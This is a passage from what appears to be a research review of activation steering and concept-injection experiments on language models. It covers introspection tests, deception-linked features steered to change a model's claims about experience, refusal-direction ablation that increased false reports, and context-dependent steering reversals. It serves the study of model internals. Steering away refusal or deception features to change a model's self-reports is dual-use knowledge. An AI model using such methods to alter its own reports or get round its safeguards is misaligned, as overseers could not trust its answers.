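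The self-referential prompt may also make the model's answers less stable, and so easier for an intervention to change. Balani and Panda (2026), in *Self-Referential Induction Increases Response Instability Relative to Unresolvable and Verifiable Questions*, collected 30 answers from Gemini to each of 12 questions and measured how much their meaning varied, with 0 for identical answers. The average was 0.343 for questions about the model's experience, asked after the Berg study's prompt, 0.192 for philosophical questions such as whether free will exists, and 0.105 for questions with a checkable answer. However, only the questions about experience followed the self-referential prompt, so their greater variation could come from the topic instead. Asking them without the prompt would show which.

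### A direction that leaves recipes unchanged

In *When Models Examine Themselves*, Dadfar (2026) reports a similar null result with a different kind of steering. He asked Llama 3.1 to make 1,000 numbered observations of its own processing and counted introspective words such as "loop" and "shimmer". To get a steering direction, he took the average activation at the word "glint" when the model was examining itself and subtracted the average at the same word when it was describing light on a lake.

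Adding this direction increased introspective vocabulary during self-examination by 0.59 standard deviations, and strengths of 2.0 to 2.6 worked best. When the model wrote code, recipes or explanations of photosynthesis, it used almost no such words at any strength up to 4.0. Dadfar concludes that the direction acts only on self-referential processing.

This null is more informative than the zeros in the Berg study in one respect. The runs about body positions show that steering can force unrelated content into a Llama model's answer to a practical question, so if the "glint" direction simply promoted introspective words, some of them should probably have appeared in the recipes. But the body-position runs used a different model and layer, and the researchers set the strength high enough to derail the answer. A matching positive control would steer with a direction for another topic at Dadfar's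 layer and strength, and check that the topic appears in the recipe.

The wording of the prompt had about twice the effect of steering. Telling the model that it was "statistical pattern-matching with no interiority" lowered introspective vocabulary by 1.17 standard deviations. Dadfar suggests that a context-dependent permission mechanism controls whether introspective content reaches the output. Such a mechanism would be a gate, but the relative size of the two effects doesn't show whether they interact or add up.

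### What the features stand for

Even under the self-referential prompt, the steering result needs a negative control. Berg and colleagues describe no trials with randomly chosen features. *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (2026) gives a suitable design, in which many random groups with the same number of features are steered to see how often they match the chosen group. McKenzie and colleagues also used random features as a control. Zeroing 26 features linked to self-correction reduced the model's restarts by 25%, whereas zeroing random features did not reduce them.

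Random disturbance probably does not explain the whole gap between 0.96 and 0.16, because all six plotted features moved the answers in the same direction. It is less clear that "deception" is the right name for what these features share. McKenzie and colleagues call Goodfire's automatic labels unreliable for many features. *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (2026) cites Korznikov and colleagues, who found that random features did about as well as trained SAEs on several standard tests, including causal editing. It also cites Ronge and colleagues, who found that the effects of SAE steering in Llama 3.1 depended heavily on layer, strength and context.

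*Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) makes a different objection, that a model might claim experiences because people do so in its training text, without representing the claim as a performance. Deception features would then play no part. Berg and colleagues list this possibility among their limitations. Their steering result doesn't rule it out, even though changing the features changed the answers, because an intervention can work along a direction the model wasn't using, as in GPT-2's layer-8 MLP. Recording how active these features are while the unsteered model affirms or denies experience would be a more direct test.

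*The State of AI Consciousness Research*, a 2026 survey that grew out of a talk by Berg, describes unpublished work by Berg, Geoff Keeling and Winnie Street that may provide evidence on the missing positive control. Without steering, two copies of Llama 3.3 70B in free conversation don't drift into talking about their own consciousness. The copies do so when the researchers amplify features linked to sincerity, but amplifying sycophancy or agreeableness doesn't have this effect.

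If that holds up, steering can make the same model claim experience without the self-referential prompt. The survey gives no rates, and a long conversation between two copies of a model could become self-referential on its own, so the result isn't yet a control for the comparison prompts. The researchers treat amplifying sincerity and suppressing deception as two forms of one effect. Amplifying the sincerity features after the history prompt and then asking the direct question would show whether the model could report experience in that context.

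## Concept injection and how the model is asked about it

In concept injection, a form of steering, researchers add a vector for a concept, such as "bread", to the model's activations and ask the model whether it notices an injected thought. They know whether they added a vector, and which one, so they can mark the answer right or wrong, whereas nobody can check a model's answer to "Are you conscious?" against the truth.

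The effect of an injection depends heavily on the prompt. In one model, the same injection raised the probability of "yes" by 0.1 percentage points under one prompt and 39 points under another.

### Asking Claude about injected thoughts

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested nine Claude models from Anthropic. To make a vector for a word, he recorded the residual stream just before the model replied to a request such as "Tell me about bread", then subtracted the average recording for other words. In the test, the user claimed to be a researcher who could inject "thoughts" into the model and would do so on half the trials. The user then asked whether the model detected such a thought and, if it did, what the thought concerned. The injection started just before this question and continued throughout the answer.

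If the question were "What are you thinking about?", a steered model might say "bread" only because the vector promotes that word, but the vector doesn't obviously promote the word "yes". Lindsey therefore counted a response as a success only if the model stayed coherent, named the concept correctly, and claimed to detect a thought before it mentioned the concept.

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the nine models claimed to detect one.

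Injection worked best in Opus 4.1 at a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model, with strengths of 2 and 4. The model usually denied noticing anything when injections were weaker, and it broke down when they were much stronger. For example, injecting "vegetables" too strongly produced the answer "fruits and vegetables are good for me". A researcher who tried only one layer and strength could easily have found no successes.

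The explanation in the prompt also helped. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injection raised the rate of affirmative answers from 20% to 42%, but just 2 of 50 answers seemed to reflect the injected concept. In another variant, Lindsey invited the model to talk about any concept it liked if it detected nothing. The success rate was still 18%, so the model was probably not claiming detection just so it could mention the concept.

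### Adding a document about introspection

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) varied the prompt systematically in *Latent Introspection*, mainly with the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. They injected a concept vector only while the model processed the first part of the conversation, whose text they had fixed in advance. They then removed the vector and asked the model about the injection. The model could detect the injection only through the activations it had stored for those earlier tokens, because the text was the same with and without the injection.

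The table gives the average probability of "yes" when the prompt correctly described the method. In the second row, the prompt also contained a document that explained how a transformer can access its earlier states and included the abstract of Lindsey's paper.

| Prompt | No injection | Injection |
|---|---|---|
| No document | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Document about introspection | 0.8% | 39.9% |

The injection multiplies the odds of a "yes" by about 1.5 without the document and by about 80 with it. These ratios are rough because they come from rounded averages over nine concepts, but rounding can't explain such a large difference. The document therefore increases the effect of the injection, and doesn't only raise the starting odds of a "yes". In the consciousness study, the self-referential prompt might only have raised the starting odds, with steering adding the same amount under every prompt.

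It is less clear that the document works because it is accurate. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also told the model, falsely, that they had retrained its weights to favour a concept. With the document, accuracy was 84% under this false description and 70% under the true one. Accuracy is the average of the rate of "yes" with an injection and the rate of "no" without one, so guessing gives 50%. Accuracy also reached 84% when they replaced the document with meaningless Latin filler and used a vaguer prompt, which asked whether some concept seemed "particularly salient".

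The effect of the document also varies between models:

| Model | Accuracy without document | Accuracy with document |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 50.1% | 69.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 55% | 88.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75.2% | 37.9% |

With the document, Llama 3.3 70B answered "yes" 97% of the time without an injection and about 73% of the time with one. So a prompt that elicits detection in one model can ruin the measurement in another.

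*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) did not reproduce the effect in Qwen2.5-72B, according to Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, whose own result for that model helps explain why. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also found only weak detection without a document, but any of their five documents, including one about gardening, raised accuracy to between 79% and 94%.

### A signal that the final layers reduce

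Without the document, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B almost always answered "no". Sampling would require about 39,000 answers per condition for an 80% chance of distinguishing a 0.3% rate of "yes" from a 0.2% rate. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues avoided this by reading the model's answer probabilities directly.

They also looked at earlier layers with the logit lens, which converts the residual stream at an intermediate layer into token probabilities as if it were the final layer. The difference between injected and normal runs appeared at about layer 48 of 64, well after the injection at layers 21 to 42. At layers 58 to 62, the probability of "yes" approached 100% in injected runs. The last two or three layers then reduced it sharply. This rise and fall appeared under every kind of prompt, including the one where the final answer hardly changed.

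We can't tell from a null result in the final output whether the injection left no trace in the later layers or produced a signal that the last few layers cancelled.

The logit lens reads activations without changing them, so it can't show whether the model uses the "yes" at layer 60, which might be only a by-product. The natural next test would be to intervene on the final layers and see whether the "yes" then reaches the output, but Pearson-Vogel and colleagues did not do this.

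Injection might also raise "yes" in the middle layers whatever the question, in which case the signal would have nothing to do with detection. Lederman and Mahowald (2026) tested this in two larger models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*. Even when these models denied noticing an injected thought, the ratio of "yes" to "no" in the middle layers was far higher than without injection. For ordinary questions whose answer is "no", injection mostly left the ratio the same or lowered it.

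Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also asked Qwen2.5-Coder-32B to pick the injected concept from a numbered list of nine. They measured how much information the model's choice, as read at layer 62, carried about the true concept. The document raised this from 0.61 to 1.05 bits, compared with 3.17 for perfect identification. This rules out a signal that only registers that a disturbance occurred. But Lederman and Mahowald object that the injected concept could persist in the activations and influence the choice without the model recognising it as injected, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept that limitation.

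### Features that promote "no" in Gemma

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) provide causal evidence, which the logit lens does not, though they studied a different model, Gemma 3 27B. They injected 500 concepts at layer 37 of 62 and found that the MLP in layer 45 mattered most for detection. Replacing its output with its average from runs without an injection lowered the detection rate from 39.0% to 24.2%. It was also the only component that clearly raised the rate when they patched its output from an injected run into a normal one.

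They then divided the MLPs' activity into features, much as a sparse autoencoder does, and found two important groups. "Gate" features promote the answer "no" and are most active when there is no injection. "Evidence carriers", in earlier layers, respond to injected vectors and suppress the gates. There are hundreds of thousands of evidence carriers, each with a small effect, so removing the top few changes little. Removing all of them roughly doubled the activity of the main gate.

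Macar and colleagues tested the top 200 gates in both directions. Resetting them to their normal values during an injection lowered detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. Patching their values from an injected run into a normal one made the model claim an injection up to 25.1% of the time. The same tests on the 200 features that most strongly promote "yes" had no meaningful effect, which is informative because the procedure had worked on the gates. In this model, detection seems to depend on removing a default "no" rather than on adding a "yes".

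These features are gates in a slightly different sense than in earlier sections, because the injection itself opens or closes them. Nobody has shown that a document about introspection affects them. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues consider them a plausible counterpart to the late drop in their own model, but did not test this.

Training also affects how readily the model reports an injection. When Macar and colleagues removed a direction associated with refusing requests, detection at a lower strength rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false claims rose from 0% to 7.3%. The gates remained after this change, so refusal and the gates are at least partly separate. In another experiment, a single vector trained to improve the model's reports raised detection of concepts not used in its training by about 75 percentage points, without any false claims. A low detection rate under the standard prompt is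 therefore a poor estimate of what the model can detect.

The base version of Gemma, which has had no chat training, reported an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. OLMo 3.1 32B has public checkpoints from each stage of training, and its ability to detect injections appeared only after the stage that trains the model to prefer one answer over another.

Prompt wording affected the results less in Macar and colleagues' experiments than in Pearson-Vogel and colleagues'. Gemma and Qwen3-235B both showed moderate detection and made no false claims when told that only 20% of trials contained an injection, or when invited to discuss another concept instead. Requiring a rigid "Detection: Yes/No" format suppressed detection in Gemma but not in Qwen. Asking without any explanation, or describing injections as "strong associations", lowered detection and increased false claims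 in both models.

The model's answers also depend on the role it plays. When Macar and colleagues swapped or removed the user and assistant roles in Gemma, detection fell but stayed above zero, and the model still made no false claims. When they recast the conversation as a story or as a dialogue between Alice and Bob, the model began to claim injections that had not happened.

Two differences between the studies could explain their conflicting findings about prompts. Macar and colleagues kept injecting the concept while the model answered, whereas Pearson-Vogel and colleagues stopped before asking the question. They also used different models, and the choice of model can matter a lot, since the document had opposite effects in Qwen and Llama.

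### Does steering make the model say "yes" to anything?

If an injection makes "yes" more likely after any question, a model could appear to detect the injection even if it can't. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025) found this bias toward "yes" in Llama 3.1 8B. They measured the logit of "YES" minus the logit of "NO". Their strongest injection at the first layer raised this difference by 3.19 when they asked about an injected thought, and by 3.22 when they asked unrelated questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts had a correlation of 0.999.

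The detection test had appeared to be 97.3% accurate at that setting, once corrected for the model's preference for "NO". The control question accounts for all of that accuracy. The model started 3.96 logits in favour of "NO", so "NO" stayed ahead on average even after this shift. Counting answers would therefore have missed both the apparent ability and the bias that explains it.

Questions without a yes-or-no answer avoid the problem. When Hahami and colleagues injected a vector into one of ten sentences and asked the same model which sentence it was, the model chose correctly up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. This worked only for injections in early layers. So the small model has usable information about the injection that the yes-or-no question failed to reveal.

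Larger models do better on the simple control. Lindsey found that injection did not make Opus 4.1 answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions whose answer was "no". Lederman and Mahowald found little bias of this kind in either of their models, with exceptions such as "Do you have a special interest in fruits?", to which Qwen3-235B answered "yes" 22.7% of the time. (When it wrongly named an injected concept, about three-quarters of its guesses were "apple".)

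However, these controls lack the elaborate setup of the injection prompt, so Lederman and Mahowald kept the claim about 50% of trials and replaced the question with an absurd one about whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow's mind. Without steering, Qwen3-235B always said "no". With steering, its "yes" answers peaked at layer 30, at 12% to 16% of coherent answers, compared with detection rates of 30% to 60% for its own injected thoughts. With a similar setup, it claimed to feel that it had hands 29% of the time at layer 30 and the highest steering strength.

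Lederman and Mahowald conclude that a bias towards "yes" explains some of the reports but not all of them. The gap between the rates is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the odds of "yes" may have differed between the two questions before steering, as they may have between the prompts in the consciousness study. The odds differ only about sixfold between 16% for the cow and 54%, the model's average detection rate at layer 30, and a few dozen unsteered trials could easily miss a difference of that size. Comparing logits with and without steering, as Hahami and colleagues did for their control, would settle this. The logit-lens results on ordinary questions count against a general push towards "yes", but they don't cover questions with the injection setup.

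In another control, Lederman and Mahowald asked Qwen whether a different model had received an injection. At many layers, Qwen said yes about as often as it claimed to detect an injection in itself, though it had no evidence about the other model. At some early layers it said yes much less often about the other model, which at first looked like evidence that it had direct access to its own state. But the prompt about the other model was longer because it quoted the whole conversation. When they asked Qwen about itself in an equally long prompt, its detection rate fell as well, and they withdrew the interpretation.

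Even a real signal may not be specific to injections. Singh and colleagues used prompt text to push four open models towards a concept, without changing their activations directly. The models often reported an injection even after instructions explained the difference. A general sensitivity to unusual states could produce that pattern. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues reply that text also changes activations, so a model might detect the change correctly and be wrong only about its source.

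### No successes on Llama 3.1 405B

In a forum post, an independent researcher reported failing to replicate Lindsey's result on Llama 3.1 405B. There were no successes in 400 injected trials and no false claims in 80 trials without an injection. The main test used two concepts, love and text in capital letters, at layer 84 of 126, two-thirds of the way through the model, as in Opus. Further tests at layers 70, 90 and 100 also found nothing. Below a strength of about 11, the answers made sense but didn't mention the concept, while at higher strengths the model named the concept but wrote nonsense.

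The researcher tentatively concluded that the ability comes from Anthropic's particular training. There are at least three ways to read the null:

- Llama 3.1 405B lacks the ability.
- It has the ability, but the prompt didn't elicit it.
- The layer or strength was wrong.

Lederman and Mahowald's results for the same model make the first reading hard to accept in full. They used 821 concepts and almost the same prompt. At layer 30, the model detected the injection in 31.7% of coherent answers and named the right concept in 12.9%. It made no false claims of detection in 50 unsteered trials. Their standard was easier to meet, since they excluded incoherent answers and judged the concept leniently. A bias towards "yes" may also explain some of the detections, since they ran most of their closest controls only on Qwen. Llama may therefore rarely or never meet Lindsey's full standard.

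Their success with a similar prompt also means the prompt isn't necessarily the problem. A better prompt might still help, but adding a document about introspection would be risky, given its effect on Llama 3.3 70B.

The choice of layer is the most likely problem. Lederman and Mahowald found the highest detection rate at layer 30, a quarter of the way through, and the lowest, 4.3%, at layer 70. At layer 80, close to the layer in the forum post, the model named the right concept in only 0.7% of coherent answers. The main test had 160 trials at strengths below 11, where answers still made sense. If the true success rate were 0.7%, 160 trials would produce no successes about a third of the time.

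Testing only two concepts further weakens the null result. In Gemma, the detection rate was 97% for "trees" and 0% for "monuments", so even hundreds of trials with two concepts can't show how a model handles concepts in general. The researcher also ran the model at reduced numerical precision to save memory and acknowledged that this could have disrupted the injection.

The nonsense about capital letters shows that the vector affected the output, but not that the model could have reported it coherently in this setup. A better test would inject several dozen concepts at layer 30, at strengths chosen to keep the answers coherent, and record the logits of "yes" and "no" as well as the text.

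## Chat format, thinking mode and long conversations

A dialogue's format and history can determine which mode the model is in, just as the wording of a question can. Researchers have intervened on activations in chats, with visible reasoning on or off, and after long conversations. Only the study of long conversations compares the same intervention inside and outside the mode.

### "Can't answer" features

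When Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, continues the plain text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it writes "Pickleball". The model has no information about an athlete of that name, so the answer is a guess. If a user asks about Batkin's sport in a chat, the model writes that it is sorry but can't find a record of him.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced the apology with an attribution graph, which maps how the features active on one prompt raise or lower one another. The graph comes from a replacement model, which replaces the neurons in Haiku's MLPs with 30 million features. It is therefore only a hypothesis about Haiku, so they tested it by changing feature strengths in Haiku itself.

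In the graph, features that respond to the chat format in general activate a group of "can't answer" features, which promote the apology. Features for unfamiliar names activate the same group. When the question is about Michael Jordan, "known answer" features suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model answers "Basketball". So in a chat, the model declines to answer unless it recognises the name.

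The table lists the main interventions. Josh Batson is one of the study's authors. Andrej Karpathy is a well-known AI researcher, and the unaltered model credits him with a famous paper he didn't write.

| Question in the chat | Intervention | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Which sport does Batkin play? | Activate "known answer" features | Names a seemingly random sport, in one case chess |
| Which sport does Jordan play? | Suppress "known answer" features | Sometimes gives an uncertain reply such as "Hypothetical" |
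| Which sport does Jordan play? | Activate unfamiliar-name features | Doesn't refuse |
| Name a paper by Batson | Activate "known answer" features | Makes up an answer |
| Name a paper by Karpathy | Suppress "known answer" features | Refuses once the suppression is strong enough |

Most of these results fit the graph. The missing refusal for Jordan surprised Lindsey and colleagues, but a gate could explain it. The "known answer" features were presumably still active on that prompt, and they may have kept the "can't answer" features off regardless of the input from the unfamiliar-name features. Activating the unfamiliar-name features while suppressing the "known answer" features would test this.

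Lindsey and colleagues also needed interventions much stronger than the features' normal activations, which they take as a sign that they found only part of the mechanism. Interventions that strong may also work through mechanisms the model doesn't normally use.

### The untested prediction for plain text

All five interventions used the chat format. The plain-text prompt about Batkin appears in the study only as an example of what the model normally does. If the explanation is right, suppressing the "can't answer" features in plain text should change nothing, because they should already be inactive without the chat format. The study doesn't test this prediction.

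That experiment would add little, because the model already names a sport when the prompt is plain text. Removing the features can't make it decline any less, so the result would be a floor effect whether or not they were active. Recording how strongly the features activate on the plain-text prompt would be more useful and wouldn't need an intervention.

A better intervention would activate the "can't answer" features in plain text, at the strength they reach in a chat. If the model then stopped naming sports, the chat format would matter mainly because it activates these features. If the model still named one, the format might also control a later step in the pathway. The measure would have to suit plain text, where "I apologize" is an odd way to finish "Michael Batkin plays the sport of". The logit of a word such as "unknown" might reveal an effect that a count of apologies would miss.

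The graph can't replace these tests because it treats Haiku's attention patterns as fixed, so it doesn't show whether the chat format changes which words the model attends to.

The choice of features could also produce a misleading null result. Lindsey and colleagues found that features for particular kinds of harm are active mostly in ordinary text, while features for harmful requests in general are active mostly in chats. Feature dictionaries they trained only on ordinary text contained very few refusal features. If the same is true of "can't answer" features, a researcher using such a dictionary might find nothing to suppress and conclude that the mechanism doesn't exist.

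The forum post *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b* describes an intervention on the plain-text prompt about Batkin. Boosting features for Michael Jordan in this small Google model raised the probability of "basketball" from 3.4% to 12.5%, which made it the top answer. But this intervention supplies a particular fact in a different model, and the post does not test the "can't answer" features.

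### The state that starts visible reasoning

Many open models let users turn visible reasoning on or off through the prompt. *Local Residual Controllers for Thinking-Mode Entry in Open Language Models*, an anonymous 2026 conference submission, reports where the model holds that setting just before it starts to write. The researchers ran the same question with thinking on and off, saved the residual stream at the last two tokens of one prompt, and patched it into the other. They counted a patch as successful if the resulting next-token probabilities were closer to those of the run that supplied the patch than to those of the original run that received it.

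In Qwen3.5-4B, patches turned thinking on from layer 3 and off from layer 0, succeeding on all 60 prompts in both directions. In Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 4B, patches turned thinking on from layer 12 and off from layer 16, succeeding on all 12 prompts. Patches of the same size away from the end of the prompt never succeeded.

The Nemotron result is the better evidence for an internal state. Qwen's switch is at the end of the prompt, where both versions open a reasoning block and the thinking-off version immediately closes it. Patching those positions at layer 0 does little more than swap one version's last tokens for the other's. Nemotron's switch is an instruction in the system prompt, before the question, so the last two tokens should be the same in both modes. A patch at those tokens can work only after attention has carried the setting to them, which would explain why it needs a later layer.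 Patching only the attention layers' contribution was also enough in both models, while patching only the MLPs' contribution did nothing in Nemotron and little in Qwen.

The researchers then averaged the difference between the modes over 60 prompts and added this fixed vector on new prompts. On 60 competition maths problems, it moved the next token towards thinking mode every time in Qwen, Nemotron and a third model, Gemma 4 E2B. The opposite vector never did, and random vectors of the same length did in 19 of 540 trials, all in Qwen. On a more varied set of 30 prompts, including coding and factual questions, the vector worked on all 30 in Gemma and Nemotron but only 13 in Qwen.

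Success here is judged only on the next token, so a vector could succeed by promoting whichever token usually opens the reasoning. In Nemotron, the vector raised the logit of one such token by 17.9. The researchers checked for this in Qwen by leaving out the 250 tokens that best distinguished the two modes, and the vector still succeeded on 9 of 10 prompts.

The researchers separately tested whether the model goes on to reason. For 40 maths problems, they added a vector of this kind to Qwen at up to the first 64 tokens of its answer, then let it continue freely.

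| Condition | Answers with self-correction | Average length in tokens | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking off | 7.5% | 531 | 72.5% |
| Thinking off, vector added | 0% | 516 | 80% |
| Thinking on | 85% | 1,013 | 20% |

(Accuracy is so low with thinking on because the length limit cut off 95% of those answers.)

The vector cut the share of responses that opened directly with an answer from 92.5% to zero, but it didn't make responses longer or add self-correction, the most obvious signs of thinking. One possible reason is that the prompt still contained the closed reasoning block, which later tokens could attend to. The patched state seems to control how the model starts, but perhaps not everything that distinguishes the two modes.

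### A gate and a component behind it

Patching the state at the end of the prompt is meant to switch thinking mode on or off. If it works, everything that depends on the mode can change at once, so the result is weak evidence about any particular part of the reasoning. Patching a component that depends on the mode changes one part of the reasoning, such as how often the model stops to check its work, and can have its full effect only when thinking mode is on.

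*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* makes a similar division between vectors that can induce reasoning behaviours in a base model and a classifier that determines when each behaviour should occur. The base model has had no training in long reasoning.

In *From Latent Signals to Reflection Behavior*, Du, Gao and colleagues (2026) steered what looks like a component behind the gate in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Qwen3-4B-Thinking, which reason at length by default. They made two versions of each of 200 maths problems, one with a request for detailed reasoning appended and one with a request for concise reasoning. The average difference in activations between the two versions gave them a direction for the model's "thinking budget".

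They applied it in layers 8 to 15 of the DeepSeek model and 11 to 22 of the Qwen model, and measured its effect where the models had originally written "Wait". Steering towards more thinking made "Wait" and similar words more likely and lengthened the reasoning, while steering the other way did the reverse. Steering other groups of layers had less effect.

Du and colleagues did not try the direction with thinking switched off. If the gate is closed in that setting, the effect should be smaller, though perhaps not zero, because switching thinking off seldom removes it completely. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) found that Qwen3-8B with thinking off produced 646 instances of "wait" on a set of competition problems. Its answers averaged 4,062 tokens, compared with 1,729 for a similar model without a thinking mode. *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) likewise describes the off setting as a softened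 form of thinking. The remaining thinking makes a null result less likely, but it also makes the experiment more informative, because a behaviour that still occurs with thinking off can become rarer as well as more common.

### Changing both together

Neither kind of intervention is enough on its own to test the claimed gate. If steering the thinking budget does nothing with thinking off, the gate may be closed, the direction may be wrong for that model, or the steering may be too weak. If patching the entry state makes the model reason, it may do so without involving the thinking-budget direction.

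Changing both gives four runs on the same prompt, all with thinking off. The predictions are for the logit of "Wait" relative to other tokens at fixed points in the text, and they are based on the assumption that the entry state controls whether the direction can affect the output.

| Entry state | Thinking-budget direction | Predicted effect |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | Baseline |
| Unchanged | Steered | Little or no change |
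| Patched from a thinking run | Unchanged | Possibly some increase |
| Patched from a thinking run | Steered | More than the two separate effects combined |

As in the toy gate, the quantity of interest is the interaction, which is the effect of both interventions together minus the sum of their separate effects.

Steering a thinking-off prompt with the entry state patched in from a thinking-on run is a stronger test than comparing thinking-on and thinking-off prompts. The prompt, steering vector and measure are the same as in the run where steering failed, so if steering now works, the earlier failure can't be due to a useless vector or an insensitive measure. When the two prompts are compared instead, the text differs, and so does everything the model has computed from it. In the reverse test, the prompt has thinking on, and patching in the entry state from a thinking-off run should weaken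 the effect of steering.

The entry patch needs its own control, because a large disturbance might make the model easier to steer in any direction. Repeating the joint run with a random vector in place of the patch would test for this. The researcher should also apply the steering to the generated tokens, because the entry patch replaces the whole residual stream at the end of the prompt and could overwrite anything added there earlier.

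A null result in the joint run would be hard to interpret. In Qwen, the vector for starting thinking changed the opening of the answer but did not produce self-correction, so it may have only partly triggered thinking mode. Before testing the component, it would be sensible to find an entry patch that makes the model reason at length.

*Backtracking is Decorative* reports that removing an internal signal roughly halved how often reasoning models interrupted themselves to try another approach, but did not change how often they reached the right answer. Accuracy would therefore be a poor measure of this intervention's effect.

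### Steering after a long conversation

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, compared the same steering with and without the context that sets the mode. They worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B and replayed two conversations to it as though it had written its side of them. In one, the model discusses its own consciousness. In the other, it describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god.

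They then asked yes-or-no questions related to each conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective experiences). They also asked general questions, mostly about basic science. The correct answer was "yes" for half the questions in each set.

| Questions | No conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% correct | 95.0% | 95.0% |
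| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | not reported |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not reported | 0% |

Lampinen and colleagues do not state how many questions each set contains. The percentages fit 22 questions on consciousness and 18 on chakras, or multiples of those numbers.

To find a direction for steering, they recorded activations just before the model answered the general questions and fitted a classifier to predict whether the correct answer was "yes". With no conversation in the prompt, steering along this direction made "yes" more likely for both topics, as intended. After the consciousness conversation it still did. After the chakras conversation, the same steering made "no" more likely. (They plot these shifts without giving figures for them.)

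To keep the direction usable even when the model was giving inverted answers, they included "opposite day" prompts in the examples for fitting the classifier. These prompts tell the model that it is opposite day and show it a few wrong answers, which lowers its accuracy on general facts to 11.8%. The direction still reversed after the chakras conversation.

In a separate analysis, Lampinen and colleagues found a factuality direction in the activations at the answer. Both conversations inverted this direction for questions on their own topic, so that the model represented false answers as factual and true ones as not factual, but only the chakras conversation reversed the effect of steering. An inverted representation at one position therefore doesn't predict what steering will do at another, and they caution that the two positions play different roles.

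They favour role play as the explanation. When the model acted out both sides of an argument about its consciousness, its factuality representations flipped back and forth as the speaker changed. These representations changed much less after science-fiction stories that the prompt presented as fiction. Steering the model at successive turns of the argument would show whether the role also determines the direction of the steering effect.

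### Reversals and averages

Unlike a null, a reversal shows that the intervention affected the output and that the measure could detect the effect. This rules out a closed gate, an intervention that was too weak and a floor effect. The context has changed the sign of the effect. A reversal is worse than a null for anyone hoping to use the direction to control the model, because pushing harder may produce more of the wrong behaviour.

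A reversal still needs a negative control. If the chakras conversation had left the model answering "yes" to everything, almost any disturbance might have made "no" more likely. The accuracy of 0% counts against this, since a model that gets every question in a balanced set wrong must answer "yes" to only half of them. Steering with a random direction of the same size would be a more direct check. Steering the model on the general questions after the chakras conversation, where it is still 95% accurate, would also help. If "yes" became more likely there, the reversal would depend on the topic of the question as well as the conversation before it.

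Two conversations are too few to estimate how common reversals are, but they show that a direction tested in one long conversation may behave differently in another.

Reversals can also disappear when researchers average over contexts. Suppose steering raises the logit difference between "yes" and "no" by 2 when there is no conversation, and lowers it by 2 after a conversation like the one about chakras. If a share p of the test prompts has no conversation, the average effect is

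2p − 2(1 − p) = 4p − 2

With equal numbers of each, the average is 0, although steering changed the output by 2 every time. With three-quarters of the prompts free of conversation, the average is +1. The average therefore depends as much on the mix of prompts as on the direction. With equal numbers, testing more prompts would make the misleading null result look more convincing, because the confidence interval would narrow around 0.

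A researcher who knows which contexts matter can avoid this by reporting the effect separately for each one. Otherwise, the researcher can look for signs of the problem in the spread of the individual effects. Here the effects would cluster around +2 and −2, whereas they would all be near 0 if the direction had no influence.

*When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) provides a real example of such cancellation, though the experiment switched thinking on and off instead of changing activations. The test used 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as a ban on commas. Tencent's Hunyuan-7B followed all the instructions in 63.4% of prompts both with and without thinking. Yet 23.5% of the prompts changed between pass and fail, with about as many improving as getting worse.

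The changes followed a pattern, although random changes could have produced the same totals. Thinking raised the pass rate by 10.6 percentage points for instructions that require planning, such as those about the answer's overall structure, and lowered it by 9.2 points for instructions that require an exact local form. Senthil Kumar had sorted the instructions into these groups using results from Qwen3 models, so the grouping wasn't fitted to Hunyuan.

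Patching activations between the modes also fixed some kinds of failure more often than others. In four Qwen3 models, Senthil Kumar took prompts that passed in only one mode and patched activations from the passing run into the failing one. Averaged over layers, the patches fixed 32% to 58% of the failures on exact form, depending on the model, but only 14% to 40% of the failures on planning.

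## When a null outside the mode counts as evidence for the pathway

Suppose a researcher claims that a pathway affects the output only when the prompt contains worked examples. Patching one of its components changes the answer when the examples are present and does nothing when they are absent. The null result may be evidence for the pathway, because the claim predicts it and a pathway that works under every prompt would probably have produced an effect. On the textbook interpretation that Lincroft and colleagues give, the null would instead mean that the relevant information is elsewhere.

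### Why a predicted null can support a gate

A result supports one hypothesis over another if it is more probable under the first. An effect when the prompt contains examples can't distinguish a gated pathway from an ungated one, because both predict it. A null result without examples can, but it fits an irrelevant component at least as well as a gated pathway, since intervening on an irrelevant component should have no effect in any prompt. Only the two results together favour a gated pathway over both alternatives.

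The claim is also falsifiable. If the patch had worked just as well without examples, the researcher would have had to drop the claim that there is a gate.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, describes a pattern of intervention results that gives strong evidence for a circuit: patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement circuit preserves it, and the effect carries over to new examples. The last criterion needs a limit for a gated pathway, whose effect should carry over only to new prompts in the mode.

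### Double dissociation

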